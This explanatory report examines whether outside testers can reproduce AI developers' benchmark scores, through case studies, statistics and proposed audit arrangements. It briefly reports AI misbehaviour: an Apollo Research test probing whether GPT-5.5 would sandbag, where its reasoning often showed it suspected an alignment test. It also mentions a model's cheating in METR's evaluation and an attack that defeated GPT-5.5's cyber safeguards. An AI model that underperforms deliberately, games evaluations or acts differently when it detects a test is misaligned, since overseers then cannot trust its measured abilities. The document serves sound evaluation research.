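Many university groups can afford to run a large benchmark once. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 in API fees for testing one agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and that one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Artificial Analysis paid about $2,200 to run Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, the most it had spent on that test for any model.

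The choice of model can change the bill more than the score. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the top entry, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $1,340 and took 183 hours of running time to pass 38.2 per cent of the tasks. GPT-6 Sol passed 32.2 per cent for $318. An outsider comparing models can save money by using the cheaper one, but has to pay for Claude Opus 5.5 to check the top score.

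Repeating the developer's whole procedure costs much more than a single pass. If one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs $400, the 25 trials that Anthropic averaged for Opus 4.6 would cost $10,000. Averaging more trials makes the score more precise. For a model that solves 80 per cent of 500 tasks, the standard deviation due to chance is up to 1.8 percentage points for a single pass and about 0.4 for an average of 25. An outsider with $400 can therefore detect a score overstated by five points, but probably not one overstated by two.

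Even a single run of some tests can be expensive. ARC Prize allows up to $10,000 per run, but its fund for verifying open-source systems reimburses their makers at most $2,500 for each new high score. A developer presumably pays less than retail prices to run its own model on its own computers, so a budget that looks extravagant to an outsider may be routine for the developer.

Outside testers can be as short of time as of money. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 before its release in July 2026, it ran the older tests at two reasoning levels but ARC-AGI-3 at only one. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes this to the short testing window. Anthropic could have given ARC Prize more time without revealing anything.

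Publishing complete transcripts would reduce the expense. ARC Prize already posts replays of its runs on ARC-AGI-3, and anyone can watch them to check whether a model finished a game. A developer that did the same would let outsiders look for scoring errors and shortcuts without paying for tokens. They still could not tell from the transcripts whether the developer had run the test five times and published the best run.

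## What independent re-runs of developers' results have found

Outsiders who ran the same model have mostly got scores close to the developer's on tests with short answers. They have matched coding and agent scores less often, usually because they used a different harness or a smaller budget. In the two best-known mismatches, involving OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the company had tested a different model from the one it released.

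### How close two scores have to be

When a model gets a share p of n questions right, chance gives its score a standard error of up to

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 90 per cent on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about two percentage points. A re-run has its own standard error, so the difference between two single runs has one of about three points. Two careful testers could easily get scores four points apart, and about one time in twenty their scores would differ by more than six points.

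Under the usual test, a gap is significant if it is more than about twice its standard error. A gap that isn't significant may still be real. If a developer added three points to its GPQA Diamond score, a single re-run would fail to show a significant gap about five times in six.

The formula gives an upper limit because both testers use the same questions. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the difference between runs.

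### Science questions

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. For each developer, it chose the best model it had already tested.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
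| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps between Epoch AI's scores and the developers' was larger than one standard error, so none was significant. Epoch AI used its own standard set-up instead of copying each developer's, so the scores were similar even under somewhat different conditions. It saw no sign that any developer had inflated its score by voting over many answers.

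Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers published, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap was 1.1 points. If the gaps were due to chance, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6 per cent of the time. Developers may get slightly better results than outsiders, but seven models are too few to be sure.

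The test could have missed larger differences, because a published score had to be about four to six points off to count as significant. That threshold was probably too high. Epoch AI says that testers usually average 8 to 32 runs of this benchmark. Even eight runs would cut the random variation in GPT-5's score to less than one point, well below the 2.2 in the table. Most of the 2.2 presumably reflects uncertainty about how the model would do on other, similar questions, which can't explain a gap between two scores on the same 198 questions.

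Government testers have since matched more scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), reproduced the Chinese developer DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result for V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it also reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME mathematics contest. CAISI did this to check its own servers and settings, so it treated the developer's number as correct. A tester who does that may keep adjusting the set-up until the scores agree, which makes a match weaker evidence that the developer was right.

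That objection applies less to CAISI's other results. CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 95.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 1.5, while OpenAI reported 93.6. A developer that inflated its scores would usually report higher ones than an outside tester measured.

Accurate scores can still give a misleading picture of a model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro scored about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI, using benchmarks it had fixed in advance, found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro came within a point of Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond but trailed it by 44 per cent to 60 on PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another programming language. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so DeepSeek can't check that result.

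### Rebuilding the harness for gpt-oss-20b

A coding score is harder to match because an outside tester also needs the developer's harness. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort. It describes the tools only as a terminal tool similar to the one in Codex CLI. Anyone could download the model, but in March 2026, seven months after its release, Mavrin knew of no one who had reproduced its scores on tests that use tools (*In harmony with gpt-oss*, 2026). On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the larger gpt-oss-120b had scored 26 per cent in a general-purpose harness, compared with the 62.4 per cent OpenAI reported.

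According to the logs of those leaderboard runs, the model had called a tool named "apply_patch" 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. Mavrin suspected that the model had learned to use it in training, and set out to find the other tools it had learned.

Mavrin gave the model 651 snippets of reasoning from old logs, with no tools defined, and recorded which tools it tried to call. Mavrin also asked the model to list its tools, and it named more than 170, most of them invented. Mavrin compared this list with the calls the model had made and kept a small set of tools for listing folders, searching, and opening and editing files, plus one for running commands. The model often named tools for deleting and writing files but never called them, so Mavrin left those out.

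The message format was a separate problem. OpenAI had trained the model on a format called Harmony, but the serving software Mavrin knew of translated messages into a more common format and back. Mavrin wrote a harness that used Harmony directly. The model used tools unreliably when Mavrin put their definitions where OpenAI's published guide to Harmony said to, and reliably when the definitions were in the system message, which comes first.

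| Test | OpenAI | Mavrin | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7 | 60.4 | 56.2 to 64.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2 | 53.3 | 49.3 to 57.7 |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4 | 91.7 | 87.5 to 95.0 |

This is good evidence that OpenAI's scores were real and that others had failed to match them because they lacked the right tools and format. The near-perfect agreement on SWE-bench is partly luck, since two runs of 500 tasks would often differ by a couple of points. At high effort, Mavrin reran any task that overflowed the context window until the model gave a final answer. If OpenAI counted those tasks as failures, its conditions were stricter. The medium-effort result is a better comparison because it needed no such reruns.

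Mavrin reproduced three of the 57 scores that OpenAI's main results table lists for gpt-oss-20b, and did not run gpt-oss-120b. Mavrin attributes the larger model's 36-point gap to the harness as well, which is likely but untested.

The method also required the model's weights. A company's API normally formats messages itself, so an outsider could not have rebuilt the format in the same way for a closed model.

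### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that this was in "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025). On 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*), Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, reported that the released model scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that agreed with Epoch AI's, but the higher score received most of the attention.

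ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was "a different model" tuned for chat and that every released compute tier was smaller than the one it had tested. BusinessGhana also quotes Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the company had optimised the released model for practical use and speed.

The computing budget probably differed too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a more powerful harness and more compute at OpenAI as possible reasons for the gap. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly reaching it, so the limit in its April test was presumably about 100,000 tokens.

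OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, but that difference can't account for the whole gap. The released o3's score of 10 per cent on Epoch AI's set is 29 right answers. Even if that set included all 180 older problems, and all 29 right answers were among them, the model would have scored only 16 per cent on OpenAI's set.

Faulty problems are unlikely to explain the difference between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 per cent of the benchmark's problems. Those errors could have made both scores inaccurate, but they would have affected both tests in much the same way.

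Epoch AI tested the released model, so its score can't show how much of the gap came from the change of model and how much from the budget and harness. Results for the smaller o3-mini, which Epoch AI could run, provide a hint. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's claim that o3-mini solved over 32 per cent of the problems on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool. Epoch AI got 11 per cent. If both tested the same model, then differences in the harness, budget and problem set were enough to nearly triple the score. Epoch AI said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

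OpenAI later ran its ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. This arrangement can catch a grading error, but the grader still has to rely on the developer's account of how it ran the model and whether it handed over every run.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The cause of the Maverick mismatch is much clearer. LMArena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025 Meta entered a version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which did well but was not the version Meta had released for download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

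LMArena then added the released version, which came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. LMArena ran both versions and visitors judged them by the same method, so the change of model is the obvious explanation for the difference in rank. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

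The high ranking was accurate for the model Meta entered, but it misled people who assumed they could download that model. Meta had put "Experimental" in the name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised entries. However, Meta didn't mention that the ranking was not for the free model. LMArena later changed its rules.

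Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Maverick was within three points of Epoch AI's, so it would have been wrong to dismiss that score because of LMArena.

### Coding agents in 2026

Some of the best recent evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, because several groups have run the same models on it. A member of the benchmark's team ran every entry on its leaderboard, some in the developer's own harness and some in Terminus 2, a plain harness the team wrote. The developers' scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch announcement that also covers older models, and from Anthropic's figures in R&D World (2026).

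| Model | Developer's score | Leaderboard, developer's harness | Leaderboard, Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.6 | 83.4 ± 2.2 | 78.2 ± 2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3 | 83.1 ± 2.0 | 80.4 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7 | 78.9 ± 2.5 | 74.6 ± 2.4 |

When the benchmark's team ran the three models in the developers' own harnesses, each scored slightly lower than its developer had reported. If the error margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, no single gap is statistically significant. But the average gap of 2.4 points is nearly twice its standard error, so the developers may have had a small advantage. The models scored another three to five points lower in the Terminus 2 harness.

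These small differences are enough to change which model comes first. OpenAI's announcement lists its own score of 85.6 for GPT-5.5 next to the leaderboard's 83.1 for Fable 5, so GPT-5.5 leads by 2.5 points. R&D World lists Anthropic's own score of 84.3 for Fable 5 next to the leaderboard's 83.4 for GPT-5.5, so Fable 5 leads by 0.9. On the leaderboard, the two models were 0.3 points apart, effectively a tie.

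Later runs found larger gaps. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which covers tests up to October, gives Terminus 2 results for the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol scored 85.8 per cent (OpenAI reported 88.8), Luna 79.0 (84.7) and Terra 77.5 (87.4). Vals AI's standard errors are probably between two and three points, so chance could explain Sol's gap but not Terra's. The change of harness might explain Terra's gap, but checking that would require running Terra under OpenAI's conditions.

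Outside testers can also get different results. Vals AI also ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and got 57.3 per cent, while Terminal-Bench's team got 83.4 per cent with Codex CLI. Vals AI's Codex runs took about half as long per task as its Terminus 2 runs, possibly because something cut them short or the model was on a lower effort setting. Someone who saw only Vals AI's Codex score might have accused OpenAI of overstating its own by 28 points.

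Independent and developer scores were closer on the newer Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks. In August Terminal-Bench's team scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.0 per cent and Fable 5 at 21.4, both in Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's figures, which Vellum reprints, were 29.0 and 24.7, with standard errors of about four points. With errors that large, the comparison could have revealed only a very large overstatement.

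CAISI's SWE-bench Verified scores are mostly lower than the published ones.

| Model | Published score | CAISI's score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 87.1 ± 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |

The Claude figures are Anthropic's, and *Apodex 1.1* (2026) lists 80.6 as the highest reported score for V4 Pro. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps of 7.0 and 4.3 points. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. It tested every model with the same plain harness and token budget rather than trying to reproduce each developer's conditions, so its results don't show that the published scores were wrong.

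An outsider's harness can also be worse than the developer's. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores on the benchmark rose significantly when Epoch AI overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Anyone who had compared its earlier scores with a developer's would have blamed the developer for some of the limitations of Epoch AI's own setup. The choice of tasks matters much less here than it might have for o3. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, which it calculates would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent.

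Some coding benchmarks can't yet support a reliable comparison. Chen and Sun (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied three that score a model on how much faster it makes a program run. They re-ran each benchmark's reference solutions on different machines and checked whether the solutions still met the benchmark's rules. The solutions passed every time for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, but for only 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. If a reference solution fails on a different machine, a model's score may change there too, even if the developer reported it correctly.

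*Identical Runs, Different Results (2026)*, a study of coding agents that use open models, makes its results easier to check by including the prompts, agent versions, settings and a record of every run. It also gives the command that reproduces each main finding from the saved data. But it leaves out 43 gigabytes of full logs, so an outsider can redo the analysis but can't review everything the agents did.

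### Results that outsiders have not been able to check

OpenAI's July announcement includes scores on tests it labels as internal, which cover management consulting, medicinal chemistry and debugging AI research. Outsiders can't repeat these tests because they don't have the tasks. Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 did have tasks to run, but the model's filters blocked many of those in biology and cybersecurity.

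The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are public, but independent scores have been slow to appear. The software vendor Morph found in late 2026 that the benchmark's standard leaderboard had no entries for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a plan to track models on the benchmark with Terminus 2, which will be another test under common conditions rather than a reproduction of developers' results.

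Official testers face limits as well. When the British and American institutes assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, they could run only a few cyber tests because of how its developer hosted it. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), bases its overall estimate of the model's cyber ability on one benchmark.

The share of published re-runs that match developers' results cannot be used to estimate how often developers are accurate, because the re-runs are not a random sample of developers' claims. Testers choose popular benchmarks they can afford to run and models they can access. A large gap between the developer's result and the tester's attracts press coverage, as o3's did, while a tester who gets a match may mention it only as a check on the test setup.

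Developers sometimes have a say in what evaluators publish. OpenAI gave METR (2026) special access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without some safeguards and a guide to setting up Codex. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. They approved it, even though METR wrote that its result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. But readers can't know whether other evaluations ended without a published report.

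Developers also know which scores outsiders are likely to check. A company that exaggerated its GPQA Diamond score would risk exposure within days of launch, so it has a strong reason to report that score carefully. Because it has less reason to be careful with an internal test, the good record on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence that internal scores are equally accurate.

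## How to test when the maker controls the conditions

A tester has to decide what claim the result should support before choosing test conditions, because each claim needs different conditions. In its May 2026 playbook for outside testers, OpenAI separates claims about the most a system can do, how systems compare under equivalent conditions, and how well safeguards resist attack. Customers usually care about a claim OpenAI doesn't list, that the product works well as they receive it.

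| Claim | Suitable conditions | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do the task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget | Whether customers will see the same performance |
| System A outperforms system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, in a shared harness or a few chosen beforehand | The most that either system can do |
| The safeguards hold | The strongest credible attack within a stated budget | Whether a better-equipped attacker would succeed |
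| Customers get this performance | The released product, with its safeguards on and the limits of an ordinary plan | What the model could do without those limits |

A score from a developer's best harness is evidence of what the system can do, but it may not show that the model beats its rivals or that customers will get the same results. OpenAI accepts comparisons in which each system runs in its own optimised harness, if the evaluator labels them as comparisons of whole systems. The Luger's 1907 endurance test should have been labelled the same way, because the Luger fired its maker's cartridges while its rivals fired the government's.

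To test safeguards or ordinary use, the tester also has to know that the version being tested is the one customers will get. The UK AI Security Institute found an attack that worked on GPT-5.5 across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and built a harness that reused the attack from one turn to the next. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not verify that the final configuration of the safeguards worked. The institute therefore knew that the safeguards it attacked had a serious hole, but not whether the final ones did.

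### Crossing the conditions

Developers object that a standard harness understates what their models can do, and sometimes they are right. GPT-5.5 did worse on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness lacked compaction. OpenAI calls this kind of avoidable shortfall a measurement failure, which is fair when the claim is about what the system can do.

The objection to a custom harness is that it obscures how much of the score comes from the harness and favours whichever company put the most work into one. OpenAI concedes that building the best possible harness for every task and system is impractical, so no tester can give every competitor ideal conditions, and a developer has little reason to try to do so for a rival.

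A crossed design deals with both complaints. The tester runs each system under its maker's conditions and again under common ones, then reports every result. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, two systems attempt the same 400 tasks.

| | Maker's own harness | Common harness |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 72% | 58% |
| System B | 66% | 62% |

System A leads by six points when each system runs in its maker's harness, but System B leads by four when they share one. A tester who published only one column would not show readers that the other has a different winner. Averaging each row would also hide the disagreement, leaving scores of 65 and 64.

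The table also shows how much each system depends on its maker's harness. System A gains 14 points from its own and System B gains four, a difference of

(72 − 58) − (66 − 62) = 10 points.

Statisticians call this difference an interaction. If it were zero, the gap between the systems' scores would be the same with either harness. Here it is large enough to reverse the ranking, so nobody can say which system is better without naming the harness.

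The ten points may arise because A's maker built an unusually good harness or because the common harness happens to suit B. Running B in A's harness would help show which. If B scored 75 per cent there, A's harness would help other models too, and a buyer might do best to use it with B. If B scored 55, the harness would probably depend on something peculiar to A. Testers can also use more than one common harness, so that the result depends less on a single choice. METR does this with a small set of reusable harnesses when it estimates time horizons.

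A crossed design needs more runs than a simple comparison. With one run per cell, A's six-point lead has a standard error of up to 3.3 points and B's four-point lead has one of up to 3.5, so neither lead is statistically significant. The interaction's standard error is up to 4.8 points because it combines the errors of all four cells. Five runs per cell would cut the standard errors to about 1.5 points for each lead and 2.1 for the interaction, making all three results significant. That takes 20 runs, while comparing the systems once in a shared harness takes two.

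Testers already use parts of this design. ARC Prize publishes a standard score and an adapted one for the same model, and Terminal-Bench's team has run models both in their developers' harnesses and in its own. The 1907 board fired both kinds of cartridge from the Luger, but it fired most of one kind before the sand and rust tests and most of the other after them. AI testers can avoid a similar problem by running all the cells within a few days of each other and recording the version, because a company can change a hosted model or its filters without changing the model's name.

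The tester may have to leave some cells in the table empty because the maker won't share its test harness. The tester can then print the maker's own figure, but should label it clearly as the maker's and not as an independent measurement. Another column, with results for the product as sold, would show customers how much of the advertised performance they get.

### When the capability is dangerous

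Someone assessing danger can't ignore performance that appears only under conditions nobody can buy, though a buyer reasonably can. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once, in an expensive harness with its safeguards off, then it can do so under those conditions, even if it fails a hundred times in a cheaper harness.

The rare conditions may also become common. A harness that took a team of experts months to build may be free software a year later, tokens may get cheaper, and thieves may copy a model's weights. Attackers can build their own harnesses too. The British institute used OpenAI's own Codex to build the one it ran against GPT-5.5.

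Attackers can also keep trying after many failures. Suppose an attack works once in 100 tries and each try costs $20. Someone who makes 300 independent tries has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, for $6,000. A benchmark that allowed one try per task would record a score of 1 per cent, which could make the attack look harmless.

A series of failures is weak reassurance. If a tester makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be 3 per cent, since a system with that rate would fail every time in about one such series out of twenty. The tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row to bring the highest plausible rate down to one in a thousand, and that limit would apply only to the harness and budget used.

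A model might also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52 per cent of these trials its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether its aims match its developer's), compared with none in the control trials. A model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere, which makes the correct answers less reassuring. Apollo could see these signs only because OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning, which is another condition the maker controls.

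An apparent success in a test of dangerous abilities may come from a shortcut or a leaked answer, so evaluators have to check it like any other result. OpenAI points out that testers who allow too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe an attack is. A lone criminal could not carry out an attack this year that needs an unreleased model, no safeguards and $1 million of computing, but a government or someone inside the company might. Evaluators should therefore report which conditions produced the success, who could meet them now and how soon others might.

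### Arrangements for checking restricted conditions

A developer that won't publish everything can still let outsiders check part of it. The main ways of doing this differ in what they establish and what everyone else must take on trust.

| Arrangement | What it establishes | What others must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the harness | Whether anyone with the model can repeat the result | That the available model is the one the developer tested |
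| Lend the harness to an evaluator | Whether one outsider gets a similar result | The evaluator's skill and independence, and that the developer lent the harness it had used |
| Run the test at the developer's site with an observer | What happened in the run the observer watched | That the model and settings match those behind the published score |
| Audit the full logs | Whether the scoring was right and the system took shortcuts | That the logs are genuine and include every run |
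| Require a common baseline | How the system performs under conditions that others can use | The developer's account of any higher score |

Publishing the harness is best when it isn't dangerous, because critics can then inspect it, try it on new tasks and run a rival's model in it. Testers who borrow the harness can do the same if the loan agreement permits it. If the developer allows only a repeat of the original test, a harness tuned to that benchmark will pass by producing the same inflated score again.

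An observer at the developer's site can make the test harder to stage by choosing the tasks at random just before the run, or by bringing new ones. The observer can also compare a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with that of the model the company releases. Without that check, even a properly run test could use a different model from the one released, as happened with Meta's entry on LMArena.

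An auditor can't tell from the logs alone whether the developer has left out any runs. The developer could fix this by registering each run with the auditor before starting it. The auditor would then know how many logs to expect, and the developer would have to explain any that were missing.

If a developer will agree to only two of these arrangements, a common baseline and an audit of logs are probably the most useful pair. Outsiders can check the baseline score, and the logs help explain why the developer's own score is higher. Neither requires the developer to publish its harness.

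Evaluators often have to work with less. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, with access to the model's reasoning. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, so readers can see how much the assessment relied on the vendor's evidence.

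### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Two months later METR published a much deeper investigation into whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI helping with the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time from 12 August to 29 October. METR held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

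METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In METR's main analysis, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

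That interval is too narrow to be the full range of uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about as well. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. METR's conclusion therefore rests heavily on its other evidence, much of which the public can't see.

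Anthropic gave METR scores for models it had not released, and this access to internal data changed the result in at least two ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also argues that someone with data only on public models could attribute the change to a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The internal models make that explanation harder to defend.

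METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

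The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration overall. Nobody could have found the gap between the public and private versions without seeing the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

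However, METR did not reproduce Anthropic's scores. Brinsa notes that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The index therefore depended on scores Anthropic supplied. If the company had improved its harness or elicitation after October 2025, the index could have risen faster even if the models had not improved any faster.

There is some evidence for this worry, because the acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Rerunning several of Anthropic's models from 2024 and 2025 in its current harness would help check this. If their scores rose substantially, some of the apparent acceleration would be due to a change in test conditions.

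#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative but left METR free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

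METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on it, so readers could at least learn what kinds of evidence they were missing. Its review of Anthropic's February risk report also named the kinds of non-public evidence behind the company's claims, such as internal evaluation suites and a survey of model use. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not consider whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

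Anthropic also had some control over what METR examined. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that subject, so the published assessment can't be used to determine whether Anthropic devotes as much computing power to safety as it might claim.

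Readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the rest, so its independence matters. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Declining payment doesn't remove that pressure, because an evaluator can't do this kind of work without access.

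In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that opaque judgment is a poor basis for safety standards. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An auditor needs a clearly stated claim and a settled method for checking it, and she argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI has neither. Evaluators must therefore weigh incomplete evidence, and outsiders who can't see that evidence can't tell whether the evaluators weighed it well.

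The November assessment supports her argument. METR's team was not unanimous about the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, while Anthropic's employees had no consensus on the share. If people who have seen the evidence disagree, a reader who has seen only the conclusion can't know how another competent evaluator would have judged the evidence.

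A second evaluator could reduce this problem without giving the evidence to competitors. It would study the same confidential material and make its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates were close, readers would have more reason to trust both. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Evaluators can check one another only if their work overlaps, so dividing the subjects among them would lose much of the benefit. Mowshowitz supports another approach, having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and related evidence.

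### What the EU and the United States require

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission could use these powers to seek much of what outside testers must now negotiate for.

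The Act is less specific about the tests themselves. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", as the Act defines it, must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must document their methods and results. The Act doesn't prescribe a harness, a budget or a number of attempts. It also doesn't require an outsider to reproduce the scores in a launch announcement, or a developer to publish results under common conditions. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, developers should match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage, which is closer to the argument from danger.

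The American commitment is voluntary. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

A company could keep that promise by hiring a firm that reads its documents and never runs a model. The promise alone doesn't require the company to lend its harness, hand over complete logs, allow a test under common conditions or publish the auditor's findings. Unless later standards set those terms, they would depend on the company's contract with its auditor.
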